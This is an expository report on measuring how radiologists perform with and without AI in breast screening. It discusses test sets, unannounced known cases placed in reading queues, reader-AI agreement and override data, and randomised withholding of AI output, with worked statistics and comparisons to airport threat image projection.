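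Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, compared clinical and test readings by giving ten Australian readers mammograms that they had already reported in ordinary work. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the two readings was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could see the woman's earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they couldn't. When five other readers took the same test twice, agreement between their first and second readings was 0.77, so most of the disagreement between clinic and test was probably ordinary inconsistency. The results also suggest that a test set should include earlier images if readers normally have them.

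Soh and colleagues also saw signs of higher sensitivity in the test than in the clinic, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their choice of cases alone could have produced this difference. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity at 50%. If a reader has a 90% chance of finding each of the first ten again and a 40% chance of finding each of the others, expected sensitivity in the test is 65%, even without a laboratory effect.

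However, Miglioretti and colleagues cite an experiment in which nine radiologists did better in the clinic than on the same mammograms in a test. The effect of being tested seems to vary in size and even direction with the circumstances, so there is no standard correction for converting a test score into an estimate of clinical accuracy. Comparisons between readers, or between conditions within a test, are safer because all the readers know they are being tested.

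### An unaided half and an aided half

To adapt such a set to AI, the organisers can split it into two halves, A and B, of similar difficulty. Each reader reads one half with AI and the other without it, using the same display as in daily work. A random half of the readers gets AI on A, and the rest get it on B. Within each group, some readers should start with AI and some without it. No reader sees a case twice, so no washout period is needed.

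The balance matters because the halves will never be equally hard. Suppose two equally skilled groups have these invented sensitivities:

| | Cases 1–30 | Cases 31–60 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group 1 | 80% without AI | 82% with AI |
| Group 2 | 90% with AI | 72% without AI |

Group 1 seems to gain 2 points from AI and group 2 seems to gain 18 because the first 30 cases are easier, by 8 points with or without AI. Averaging over both groups gives 86% with AI and 76% without, a gain of 10 points. Because the two halves differ in difficulty, one reader's two scores mean little until the organisers compare each with other readers' scores on the same half in the same condition.

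The aided half also needs some cases that the AI gets wrong. In the ten sets that Taib and colleagues analysed, the software missed 41 of 328 cancerous lesions and wrongly flagged 111 of 882 cancer-free breasts at the developer's recommended threshold. This suggests that about four missed lesions and 11 false alarms would occur naturally in each set. Each reader has AI for only half the set, so they would see only about two of the missed lesions with it. Over five rounds, a programme would accumulate about 20 missed lesions, perhaps enough to reveal a serious problem across many readers but not to judge any one of them. The programme could add more AI errors from its archive, but too many would make the AI look unreliable.

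The software placed no mark on 13 of the lesions. For half of those, more than 62% of the human readers had also failed to find or recall the lesion. The balanced design accounts for this difficulty because half the readers judge each of these cases without AI.

Readers' answers need to include the location of the abnormality. In one of Taib and colleagues' cases, the software scored the cancer 7, below the recall threshold of 10, and scored another area of the same breast 15. An analysis of whole breasts would count this as correct AI output. But a reader who followed it might recall the woman for the wrong reason, and the follow-up tests might focus on the wrong area.

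### Scoring the AI on the same cases

The organisers need to run the AI on the set to find out where it is wrong, so they can also score it as another reader. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* describes a comparison of an AI with 552 human readers on two PERFORMS sets. The AI had 91% sensitivity and 77% specificity, and the readers averaged 90% and 76%.

However, AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* gives the AI's sensitivity as 84% at the threshold its developer suggested, which was not statistically significantly different from the readers' 90%. The 91% came from the same software, presumably at one of the thresholds of about 3 out of 100 that the researchers also tried, which they chose to match the readers' average performance. In one case, the software marked the cancer at a threshold of 2.91 and missed it at 3.06. The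 AI should therefore be scored at the threshold the hospital uses.

On the ten sets, the software's AUC was 0.942, compared with an average of 0.878 for 1,258 readers. Its developer, Lunit, funded the study but had no part in producing it. The comparison may favour the software somewhat if the high share of cancers led readers to make more false recalls. It also doesn't show how the software affects readers, because none of them saw its output.

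Scoring the AI in every round is still useful. If aided readers do worse than the AI alone, they may be rejecting good advice. If aided scores fall after an AI update, rerunning the old and new versions on the same images will show whether the AI's accuracy has changed.

### What a scheduled test can detect

Regularly testing readers without AI on half of a test set is probably the most practical way to look for lost skill, since readers who use AI every day may otherwise never read without it. But one reader's result is imprecise because half a PERFORMS set has only about 16 cancerous breasts. A reader who normally finds 85% of cancers would have to drop by roughly 25 percentage points between two such tests before chance became an unlikely explanation. One reader's scores with and without AI would have to differ by about as much. For the average of 40 readers, a drop of about 4 points might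 be detectable if the cases were equally hard and all the readers had declined by similar amounts.

A more serious weakness of a cut-off based on colleagues' scores is that it can miss a decline shared by all readers. If a whole programme adopts AI and everyone's unaided skill falls together, the cut-off falls too, and the number of outliers may not change. New cases each year make the decline harder to notice, because lower average scores could also mean a harder set. The organisers can check for it by repeating a small block of cases every few years and comparing the scores with those from before AI. They would have to withhold the answers to these cases, because immediate feedback would teach readers what to look for next time.

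A scheduled test can't measure everyday vigilance, because a radiologist who normally spends a few seconds on examinations the AI has rated normal may search every image carefully during the test. A good score on cancers the AI missed shows that the radiologist can find them despite the AI's output, but not that they do so at the end of a long list of routine examinations.

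## Hiding known cases in the working queue

Scheduled tests reveal little about everyday vigilance, and in ordinary work it takes a long time to learn whether a reading was correct. Kunar, Watson and colleagues note in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* that a screening centre may not learn of a missed cancer until the woman develops symptoms or comes to her next screening, up to three years later.

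A department could avoid both problems by inserting cases with known answers into the working queue without telling readers which they are. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did this with mammograms in an American hospital. They knew of no other study that had.

### One hospital's experiment

Over nine months, Evans and colleagues inserted 100 mammograms into the screening queue at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Fifty showed biopsy-confirmed cancers. Some were the images on which radiologists had found the cancer. Others dated from one or two years earlier, when the original reader had called them normal although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The other 50 mammograms came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years.

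The researchers gave each case an invented name, identity number and date of birth, but kept the true birth year. For 46% of the cases, they included earlier mammograms for comparison. Marks from CAD software were also available. Each case entered the queue once, and one of 14 radiologists read it in a batch with real patients' mammograms. If the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, a message revealed that the case was a test, and the report never became official. No radiologist reported noticing anything unusual about an inserted case.

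The insertions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Judging from those rounded figures, the radiologists read roughly 7,000 real mammograms in the same period, about 21 of them with cancer, so the inserted cancers outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one. Cancer was still rare, and Evans and colleagues thought the increase was too small to affect how the radiologists read.

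Nine months after the last insertion, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. The results exclude laboratory readings of cases the same radiologist had already seen in the queue.

| | Working queue | Laboratory session |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

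The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the queue. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. If the true miss rate in the queue were 12%, 15 or more misses would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such experiments.

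The 30% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. It also depends on which cases the researchers chose, and they deliberately included cancers that someone had already overlooked, so it does not estimate how many cancers the hospital usually missed.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers given in the laboratory. The researchers also couldn't control who read which case in the queue, so they treated the 14 radiologists as a single observer. The six laboratory readers had made 41% of the queue readings, and those readings alone showed the same pattern, though with less statistical power.

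A cleaner experiment would be impossible because radiologists would notice if even 10% of their screening cases had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% would require thousands of normal cases. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists should try harder for patients they believe to be real. This is reasonable, but radiologists in the clinic also know that a false alarm will bring a healthy woman back for tests, which gives them a reason to recall fewer women however common cancer is.

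### The prevalence effect

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. In an early experiment that Kunar and colleagues describe, people searched for a tool among overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

When targets are rare, people seem to demand more evidence before reporting one and to stop searching sooner. Demanding more evidence changes their operating point and should also reduce false alarms. Eye tracking suggests that most of the extra misses happen because people give up before looking at the target. Both habits are sensible when nearly every search finds nothing.

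In the Boston results, more than the operating point may have changed. On the simplest model of an ROC curve, a shift that cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have lowered sensitivity from 88% to about 83%, but it fell to 70%. However, with only 50 normal cases, the false-alarm rates are too uncertain to confirm that something else changed.

Evidence from other medical images is mixed. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) cite studies that found a prevalence effect in detecting lung nodules on chest X-rays and in detecting blood clots in the lung's arteries. They also cite a chest X-ray study that varied the share of abnormal cases from 2% to 28% and found no effect. According to Evans and colleagues, a reanalysis of that study found that readers' confidence ratings shifted with prevalence, even though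 the area under the ROC curve did not.

Software may change the prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues trained non-radiologists to look for masses in mammogram images with the help of CAD marks. Correct marks reduced misses, but participants missed a large proportion of the masses that CAD had failed to mark. When participants searched for several kinds of mass with CAD, the study found no prevalence effect, possibly because they were guided by the marks instead of by how often a mass appeared. If radiologists do the same with AI, they are most likely to miss the cancers it leaves unmarked. These cancers are so uncommon that a department could wait years to learn how its readers handle them, and inserting known cases would show this much sooner.

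### Adapting the method to AI-supported reading

Evans and colleagues suggested turning their method into a routine audit of individuals and groups. No clinical service appears to do this with AI-supported reading, so the procedure below is a proposal based on one experiment. Existing monitoring works differently. For example, ACR's *AI powered learning for smarter radiology education* describes Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology registry that detects disagreements between the AI and the radiologist. A disagreement alone doesn't show which was right, and a cancer that both miss produces no disagreement.

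A department could proceed as follows:

1. Ask readers for consent in advance. Tell them that unannounced cases will appear over a stated period, why, who will see the results, and what the department will and won't use them for. The 14 Boston radiologists had consented in writing to a prospective study.
2. Build a believable record. Use images from the same type of machine, with a plausible history and earlier images where a real patient would have them. Remove everything that could identify the real patient.
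3. Prepare the AI output. Run the version now in use on the images, and store what it shows, including any score or tag in the worklist.
4. Choose the mix of right and wrong output before starting, and keep it steady.
5. Assign each case at random to a reader and a time, excluding anyone who reported the original examination.
6. Stop the reader's report before it reaches a patient record, a recall letter or the department's statistics.
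7. Reveal the case to the reader, with the reference standard and an explanation of the AI output.
8. Retire the case for that reader, and for everyone once colleagues have discussed it.

Random timing matters because readers' performance can change during a session. In a reanalysis of six laboratory studies by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, sensitivity fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 CT scans, though most of the studies had only partly randomised the order of cases. Mammography sessions of 27 or 50 cases had no such decline. Kunar and colleagues cite a British study of more than a million women in which the cancer detection rate did not fall as the session went on. Timing may therefore matter more for CT than for mammography.

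#### The planned mix

Suppose a department has 14 readers and screens 20,000 women a year, 120 of whom have cancer. It decides to insert 120 cases a year, each for one reader:

| Inserted case | Number | What a reader's error could mean |
|---|---:|---|
| Cancer that the AI marks | 20 | The reader rejected right output |
| Cancer that the AI misses | 20 | The missing mark misled the reader, or the cancer is hard to see |
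| Normal case with an AI false alarm | 20 | The false alarm misled the reader, or the case looks suspicious anyway |
| Normal case that the AI rates normal | 60 | The reader raised a false alarm alone |

The largest group of inserted cases has neither a cancer nor an AI error. Without these cases, a reader who suspected a test would know that either the images showed a cancer or the AI output was wrong.

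The 40 inserted cancers raise prevalence from 0.6% to 0.8%, which readers are unlikely to notice. They have a larger effect on how reliable the AI appears. If the software misses 10% of real cancers, it misses 12 a year. If it also misses 20 of the inserted cancers, it misses 32 of the 160 cancers in the queue, or 20%, which could make readers trust it too little. False alarms are much easier to hide. If the software flags 5% of normal cases, it already produces about 1,000 false alarms a year, and another 20 make no visible difference.

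The department should also keep the mix of cancer types similar from one period to the next. In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers with AI dropped some kinds of findings more often than others. Readers in one position changed their assessment from abnormal to normal in 29% of examinations with architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance of the tissue pattern, but in only 8% of those with calcifications. In the other position, the figures were 17% and 8%. If the inserted cancers were mostly distortions one year and mostly calcifications the next, readers might seem to improve only because the cases had changed.

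One expert's opinion is a poor guide to difficulty. Radiologists missed seven cancers in the queue that all six readers found in the laboratory, and the Boston study radiologist had given six of those seven one of the two highest difficulty ratings. Only three of the eight cancers missed both in the queue and by at least one laboratory reader had such ratings. The numbers are tiny, but it seems safer to judge difficulty by how often other readers miss a case.

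#### Real or altered output

The simplest way to obtain wrong AI output is to use cases the software itself got wrong. A department of this size would collect only about 12 AI-missed cancers a year, and would know of some of them only because a reader had found them without the AI's help. The cancers that readers found are visible by definition, so the collection should also include some that were found later and were visible in hindsight. Getting 20 a year would probably require using an archive or exchanging cases with other hospitals.

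Altering the AI's output allows a tighter comparison. If the department removes the AI's mark from a cancer for half the readers and leaves it for the others, the difference in detection shows the mark's effect on that cancer. The Milan researchers altered recommendations without telling their radiologists, but they did so in an experiment. In a live queue, readers also use the output to judge how far to trust the product with real patients. Learning about reliance would not be worth giving readers a false idea of the software, so the department should alter output rarely and disclose the changes promptly.

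Real errors are easier to justify, but to interpret the results the department also needs readings of the same cancers without AI, ideally from the same queue. An inserted case without AI output would stand out in that queue unless some real patients' cases also lacked it.

Inserting known cases would be particularly informative where software sorts the worklist. Adding a few cancers with a "normal" tag, like the one in the German screening study, would show whether readers still search images with that tag properly.

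#### When to reveal a case

In Boston, radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to report it as abnormal. This protected the records, but anyone who missed a cancer received no feedback. In a routine audit, the same method would also let readers easily check whether a doubtful case was a test, by starting an abnormal report and seeing whether a message appeared.

The radiologists called about 45 of the inserted cases abnormal, or about three each, before learning that these were false patients. Over several years, messages revealing false patients could teach readers that a striking abnormality is probably a test.

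It would be better to hold every report on an inserted case without telling the reader, then reveal all the cases at the end of the day, including the normal ones and the misses. The delay creates a small risk that a reader will call a colleague about a patient who doesn't exist. This should be uncommon in screening, where radiologists read in batches hours or days after the examination, but the risk makes the method less suitable for emergency work.

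#### Repeat cases

The same system can measure intra-reader agreement in daily work. The department inserts a case, waits several months, and then inserts it again under a new identity for the same reader. The AI output must be identical both times, because otherwise the comparison also measures how the reader responds to the change in output.

Repeat cases need to stay hidden longer than other inserted cases, and the department should withhold the result of the first reading until after the second. If it revealed every case that the reader called abnormal, it could repeat only the cases called normal, and the sample would no longer represent the reader's work. The department can include real examinations that the reader has already reported, but it must make sure that the second report can't overwrite the first and that any worrying new finding reaches someone who can act on it.

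### What a few inserted cases can show

In the Boston experiment, each radiologist read only three or four of the inserted cancers on average. A reader who found four out of four could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 47%, the one-sided 95% lower bound, because a reader with that sensitivity would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

At the Boston rate, a reader would see nearly five inserted cancers a year. The bound rises slowly, even if the reader never misses one:

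| Inserted cancers, all found | Lower bound on sensitivity | Time needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 47% | 10 months |
| 10 | 74% | 2 years |
| 20 | 86% | 4 years |
| 50 | 94% | 10 years |

A poor score is equally hard to interpret. If all 14 readers had a true sensitivity of 80% and each saw four cancers, each would have an 18% chance of missing at least two. On average, two or three of the 14 would do so by chance, and a department that retrained them would be responding to bad luck. Individual results can add to a long record, but they shouldn't trigger action by themselves.

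Departments can learn more, but slowly. In the example, the 14 readers together see 20 cancers a year that the AI missed. If they find half, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 30% to 70%. After three years with the same result, it narrows to about 38% to 62%. A running chart could reveal a large deterioration sooner.

Comparing readings with and without AI takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the British experiment found on AI-missed cancers (from 71% to 39%), a department would need about 34 readings in each condition, or more than three years of insertions. If the true drop were half as large, it would need about 140 in each condition, or 14 years of insertions.

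The department could shorten this by giving each cancer to several readers. Twenty AI-missed cancers would yield 80 readings a year if four people read each one, but these would provide less information than readings of 80 different cancers. Readers would also see four times as many inserted AI misses, and might start to recognise cases that colleagues had mentioned. Pooling results across hospitals that use the same software and threshold seems better.

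### The airport precedent

Airports have for many years used a similar method called threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the security officer notices the threat and gives the officer feedback. Airports use it to show officers threats more often as well as to measure performance (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

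The UK's Department for Transport (2025) lists the image libraries it has approved for this practice on British screening equipment. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes reports that show the detection rate, the rate of alarms on ordinary bags and the number of projected images. A hospital should copy this report format, because a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate and the number of cases behind it.

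The weakness of the airport system is that some of its images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues sampled 600 projected images from 14 machines at a European airport and asked 51 officers to rate them. After correction for the sampling, 34% of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Among images with a threat among loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

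Officers at that airport detected 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats the officers would find, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They consider the scores more reliable for comparing officers, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

Hospitals have an advantage over airports because an inserted mammogram can be a complete image of a real patient, with no need to paste in a tumour. The closest airport equivalent is a ready-made image of a bag containing a threat, which experts can check in advance. Airports can use these images only where the officer can't see the actual bag. A radiologist reading a batch of screening mammograms doesn't see the patient either, so complete images can be inserted into the batch.

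Hospitals would have less data than airports on how difficult each hidden case is. At the airport in the study, each stored threat appeared 376 times in a year on average, so the operators could measure its difficulty well. In a department of 14 readers, a mammogram can appear at most 14 times before everyone has seen it. The airport experience shows that an industry can run hidden tests routinely, but not that hospitals could apply the same minimum scores to individual radiologists.

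### Objections

#### Work and realism

The extra reading takes little time. AuntMinnie reports that the British readers took 25 seconds over cases without AI prompts and 34 seconds over those with four or more. At that speed, 120 inserted cases would take the whole department about an hour a year. At the slower pace of the Boston laboratory session, they would take less than four hours. Most of the work is finding cases, preparing records and checking that nothing leaks. Evans and colleagues called their own arrangements "a challenging ad hoc process".

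Readers may still recognise planted cases, even when the images are real. An unfamiliar number format, an earlier examination with no report, or a woman who appears nowhere else in the hospital's system could give a case away. Evans told AuntMinnie that the technical difficulties included American privacy rules and inserting cancers so that they don't look like tests. At each reveal, the department should ask whether the reader had suspected anything. It can then recalculate the results without the suspected cases and withdraw any case that several readers recognise.

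#### Deception and safety

Asking readers for consent in advance removes much of the deception. They agree not to know which cases are tests, much as patients in a blinded trial agree not to know which treatment they receive. This consent is weaker if a manager can punish readers for refusing or for scoring low. But if participation is voluntary, the results may describe only the readers who are comfortable with scrutiny. A fair compromise might be to include everyone in the department's total but keep individual results confidential, at least until they are precise enough to interpret.

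Kunar and colleagues raise a different ethical limit. Inserted cases must be few enough not to disturb a reader's normal success rate, and the intervention must not interfere with their usual way of reading. This is another reason to keep inserted cancers well below the number of real ones. The example has three real cancers for each inserted one, whereas in Boston the inserted cancers outnumbered the real ones.

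A false report in a hospital's records would be a nuisance, but the most serious danger is that the filter could stop a real woman's abnormal report and delay her treatment. The system should therefore hold a report only if its identity number is in a reserved range that no patient can have, and release anything doubtful. Someone should also compare the held reports with the list of inserted cases every day. A reader who suspects a test must still treat the case as real until the department reveals that it is a test.

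#### Whether insertion changes reading

Some researchers have hoped that inserted cases would improve reading. Evans suggested to AuntMinnie that inserting cancer cases into routine work could help small clinics find more cancers, and that radiologists might read a short series with many cancers before starting their screening list. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which such a series removed the prevalence effect.

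Obvious cancers scattered among test cases have not produced a similar benefit. In *Perception in screening mammography*, Lewis, Pietrzyk and colleagues (2013) asked eight radiologists to read two versions of a set of 40 mammograms. Both versions had four cancers of medium to high difficulty, but in one, two obvious cancers replaced normal cases shortly before two of the difficult ones. The researchers hoped that seeing an easy cancer would prime the radiologists to notice the next one, but their ability to locate cancers did not improve significantly. Specificity was lower with the obvious cancers, but the difference (p = 0.43) is not evidence of harm.

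A fuller account by AuntMinnieEurope reports an average AUC of 0.884 without the obvious cancers and 0.845 with them, again not a significant difference. In another study, 16 radiologists read a set in which each obvious cancer came immediately before a subtle one, and their performance did not differ significantly between the two halves of the set. The researchers warned that the sets were small and that memory of the earlier reading could have influenced the results.

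These studies don't rule out priming in real screening. Between 10% and 15% of the test cases had cancer, and the radiologists called about 40% of the normal cases abnormal, so they were already expecting to find something. A department still has no good reason to promise that inserted cases will improve detection.

Knowing about the scheme could also make readers more careful. That would benefit patients, but the results might not apply after the testing stopped. The Boston radiologists had agreed to take part and still missed 30% of the inserted cancers, so any extra care was not enough to prevent misses.

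A department could check for such a change by inserting known cases only in randomly chosen weeks and comparing real patients' results in those weeks with results in the other weeks. With 10,000 real examinations in each group and a recall rate of about 4%, it would have a good chance of detecting a change of 0.8 percentage points in the recall rate. Each group would contain only about 60 cancers, which is too few to check for a change in cancer detection this way.

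## Measuring with real patients' cases

A hospital can learn something about its readers from records of ordinary work, without inserting test cases. Reporting systems store each report and usually record when the reader opened and closed the case. If the hospital also keeps the AI output exactly as the reader saw it, it can compare that output with the report for every patient. Biopsy results and cancer registries later show the correct diagnosis for some patients.

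| Measure | When it is available | Why a change is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between report and AI output | Same day | Both may be right, or the reader may be copying |
| Overrides of the AI | Same day | The reader may be right to override it |
| Reading time | Same day | The cases may have become easier |
| Recall rate | Within days | Readers may have changed their operating point, or the patients may differ |
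| Cancer detection rate | Weeks to months | Cancers are few, so chance has a large effect |
| Cancers that surface after a normal report | Up to three years | Nobody could have seen some of them on the images |

### Agreement and overrides

Consider again the reader who recalled 348 of 10,000 women and found 48 of 60 cancers. Suppose the AI flags 54 of those cancers and 5% of the cancer-free examinations, and that the results combine like this:

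| | AI flags | AI does not flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reader recalls | 196 (46 cancers) | 152 (2 cancers) |
| Reader does not recall | 355 (8 cancers) | 9,297 (4 cancers) |

The reader and the AI agree on 94.9% of examinations. Someone who reported every examination as normal without opening the images would agree with the AI on 94.5%, and someone who copied its output would agree on 100%. One would therefore expect an agreement rate in the mid-nineties both from a careful reader with a good AI and from a reader who doesn't look at the images.

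It helps to calculate separate recall rates for the women the AI flags and those it doesn't. This reader recalls 36% of the first group and 1.6% of the second. The person who never opens the images would recall nobody, and the copier would recall every flagged woman and no others. If the 1.6% falls towards zero after a department starts using the AI, readers may have stopped searching unflagged examinations. But 150 of the 152 recalls in that group were false alarms, so readers may just have become better at avoiding unnecessary recalls. Because only two of the 152 women had cancer, a department would need several years of data to find out which explanation is right.

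Override rates need similar care, because how often the AI is right in a disagreement depends on the reader. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a reader study from Singapore, found that consultants agreed with the AI on 84% of readings and junior residents on 81%. But when they disagreed, the AI was right in 55% of the consultants' cases and 67% of the junior residents'. These figures come from a test, but in routine work too, two readers with similar override rates can probably differ a good deal in how often their overrides are mistakes.

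A log should also record why the reader overrode the output. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, found that half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Fewer than one in five thought its false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, which may explain the distrust. A reader who dismisses most alerts may be doing the job well if most of them are false.

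### Late and one-sided outcomes

Outcomes are known soonest for the women the reader recalls. In the example, further tests confirm 48 cancers within weeks, while the 12 cancers among the other 9,652 women remain unknown. A department that calculated sensitivity at that point would get 48 out of 48. Statisticians call this verification bias, because whether anyone checks a decision depends on what the decision was.

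The AI can make the bias worse by influencing who is recalled. If readers follow its flags more often, the programme investigates more of the flagged women and fewer of the unflagged women, so it finds more cancers in the first group and fewer in the second. The AI's record then looks better even if its output has not changed. The eight cancers that the AI flagged and the reader dismissed make its record look worse, because until they are diagnosed they count as false alarms that the reader was right to reject.

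In radiology outside screening, the outcome is often known sooner. A patient with a missed brain haemorrhage may have a second scan the next day. But the patients who have a second scan are still mostly the sicker ones, so the checked cases aren't typical of the rest.

### Reviewing disagreements

Many monitoring schemes concentrate on cases where the report and the AI output differ. Assess-AI, the American registry, does this on a large scale. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), a language model extracts the radiologist's finding from each de-identified report, and the registry compares that finding with the AI output. The registry covers about a dozen uses of AI, including detecting brain haemorrhage, collapsed lung and pulmonary embolism. Hospitals can compare their figures with national ones and investigate their own cases where the report and the AI disagree.

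This is an efficient way to find errors. In the example, reviewers would look at 507 of the 10,000 examinations, which contain ten of the cancers. But nobody would review the four cancers that both the reader and the AI missed.

Over-reliance adds errors to this blind spot. Suppose readers stop searching unflagged examinations carefully and miss the two cancers they used to find there, so the shared misses rise from four to six. There are then fewer disagreements to review, and the AI appears to have missed nothing, because its misses were visible only when readers caught them. A registry that treats the report as the truth would record the readers' decline as an improvement in the AI.

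Estimating the number of cancers missed by both the reader and the AI from the other three groups can give a figure that is far too low if it assumes that their errors are independent. Under that assumption, the expected number is the cancers only the reader found, times those only the AI found, divided by those both found. In the example, this gives 2 × 8 ÷ 46, or about 0.3, but the true number is four because faint cancers are hard for both. The assumption is even worse if the reader has seen the AI output.

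The direct remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. This works for common findings such as fluid around the lungs. In cancer screening, however, if reviewers rechecked 500 of the 9,297 examinations that both called normal, only about one such review in five would find a cancer. Screening programmes have to rely on follow-up or inserted cases instead.

### How a Swedish panel treated AI flags

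Disagreements over real cases can also reveal under-reliance on AI. Karin Dembrower, a radiologist at the Karolinska Institute, and her colleagues studied nearly 55,000 Swedish women whose mammograms were read by radiologists and a commercial AI. Murphy reports in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* that any radiologist or the AI could flag an examination for a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. They discussed 5,489 examinations and recalled 1,348 women.

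| Who had flagged the examination | Share recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | Below 25% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as one flagged only by the AI. The recall rate rose to 57.2% when a second radiologist also flagged her, but only to 38.6% when the AI did. Yet cancer was found far more often among women recalled after a flag from the AI alone. The percentages in the last column are almost certainly shares of the recalled women, since the panel recalled too few of the AI-only cases for 22% of those cases to have had confirmed cancer. If so, 1,000 flags from a single radiologist led to 142 recalls and about five confirmed cancers, while 1,000 flags from the AI alone led to 46 recalls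 and about ten confirmed cancers.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that the panel applied a stricter standard to the AI's flags than to those of colleagues. The yield describes only the women the panel recalled, not the ones it came closest to recalling. If the AI mostly flagged obvious cancers and obvious false alarms, a panel that applied the same standard to everyone would also recall few of the women it flagged and find cancer in many of those recalled. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the women whom the AI flagged and the panel dismissed, and compare their cancers with those among women dismissed after a radiologist's flag.

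The result is hard to reconcile with *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, in which 25 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists said they would trust AI assessments to a high or fairly high degree. It also contrasts with the laboratory experiments in which readers followed wrong AI output. Those readers mostly worked alone with the output in view, whereas the Swedish panel discussed cases as a group after someone had singled them out. The same radiologist could plausibly over-rely on AI in the first setting and under-rely on it in the second.

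### Withholding the AI at random

To learn what readers would have decided without the AI, which routine records can't show, a hospital can hide or delay the AI's output for a random share of real cases. The software still runs on every case and stores its output, so the hospital knows which examinations the AI flagged in both groups. It can then compare how readers handled flagged and unflagged examinations when they saw the output and when they didn't.

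The hospital has to choose what to randomise, and each choice answers a different question.

In a by-case design, the AI is on for one patient and off for the next. This estimates what the output adds on a single examination for readers who use AI all day. It needs the fewest cases because the same readers contribute to both groups. The display must show clearly when the AI is off, or readers will take the absence of marks as reassurance. However, readers who know the AI is off may look harder at those cases than they would in an ordinary session without AI.

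Switching AI on or off by session or day comes closer to how people would work during an outage, because they settle into reading without it. In ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in colonoscopy, the AI processor switches itself on or off according to the date. Staff who know the schedule must not be able to choose which patients come on which day.

When AI is assigned by reader, some readers have it for months and others don't. The comparison then includes the effects of long-term use, such as learning, growing trust or fading skill. This is difficult because a department has few readers, and they differ in ability to begin with.

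*By hospital.* *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) describes a study in which the US Veterans Health Administration equipped randomly selected facilities with AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the results for more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. This comparison estimates the effect of making AI available, whether or not doctors used it. It doesn't show how the doctors with AI would now perform without it. An accompanying editorial warned that the devices could hide trainees' lack of skill until the trainees had to work without them.

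#### Carry-over

Readers carry habits from one condition into the other, which can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose readers had a sensitivity of 80% before the hospital introduced the AI. A year later, they reach 84% with it and 76% on cases where the hospital withholds it. The randomised comparison shows a benefit of 8 percentage points, but sensitivity with the AI is only 4 points higher than it was before. If readers had instead learned from the AI and reached 82% without it, the same comparison would show a benefit of only 2 points.

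Both figures are correct. Patients would lose the 8 points if the system failed tomorrow, and they gained the 4 points when it was introduced. Longer blocks with and without AI reduce carry-over from one case to the next, but they don't reduce a change in skill that has built up over a year. To detect that change, a hospital needs unaided results from before it introduced the AI, and preferably results over the same period from hospitals that never had it.

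#### When withholding is ethical

Withholding AI is easiest to defend while unaided reading is still accepted care and there is real doubt about whether the AI benefits patients. The ethics committee in Poland waived patients' consent for ACCEPT on the grounds that the device was approved and minimally invasive, and that the trial aimed to improve the quality of screening and studied how to deliver a health service. Colonoscopy was routine there both with and without AI.

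Withholding AI output becomes harder to justify as evidence of its benefit grows. The Veterans result makes long-term withholding in colonoscopy harder to defend than it was in 2021, although nobody has yet shown that finding the extra adenomas prevents cancers. Where software has replaced one of two human readers, hiding its output would leave the patient with a single reading, so the programme would have to bring back the second human reader.

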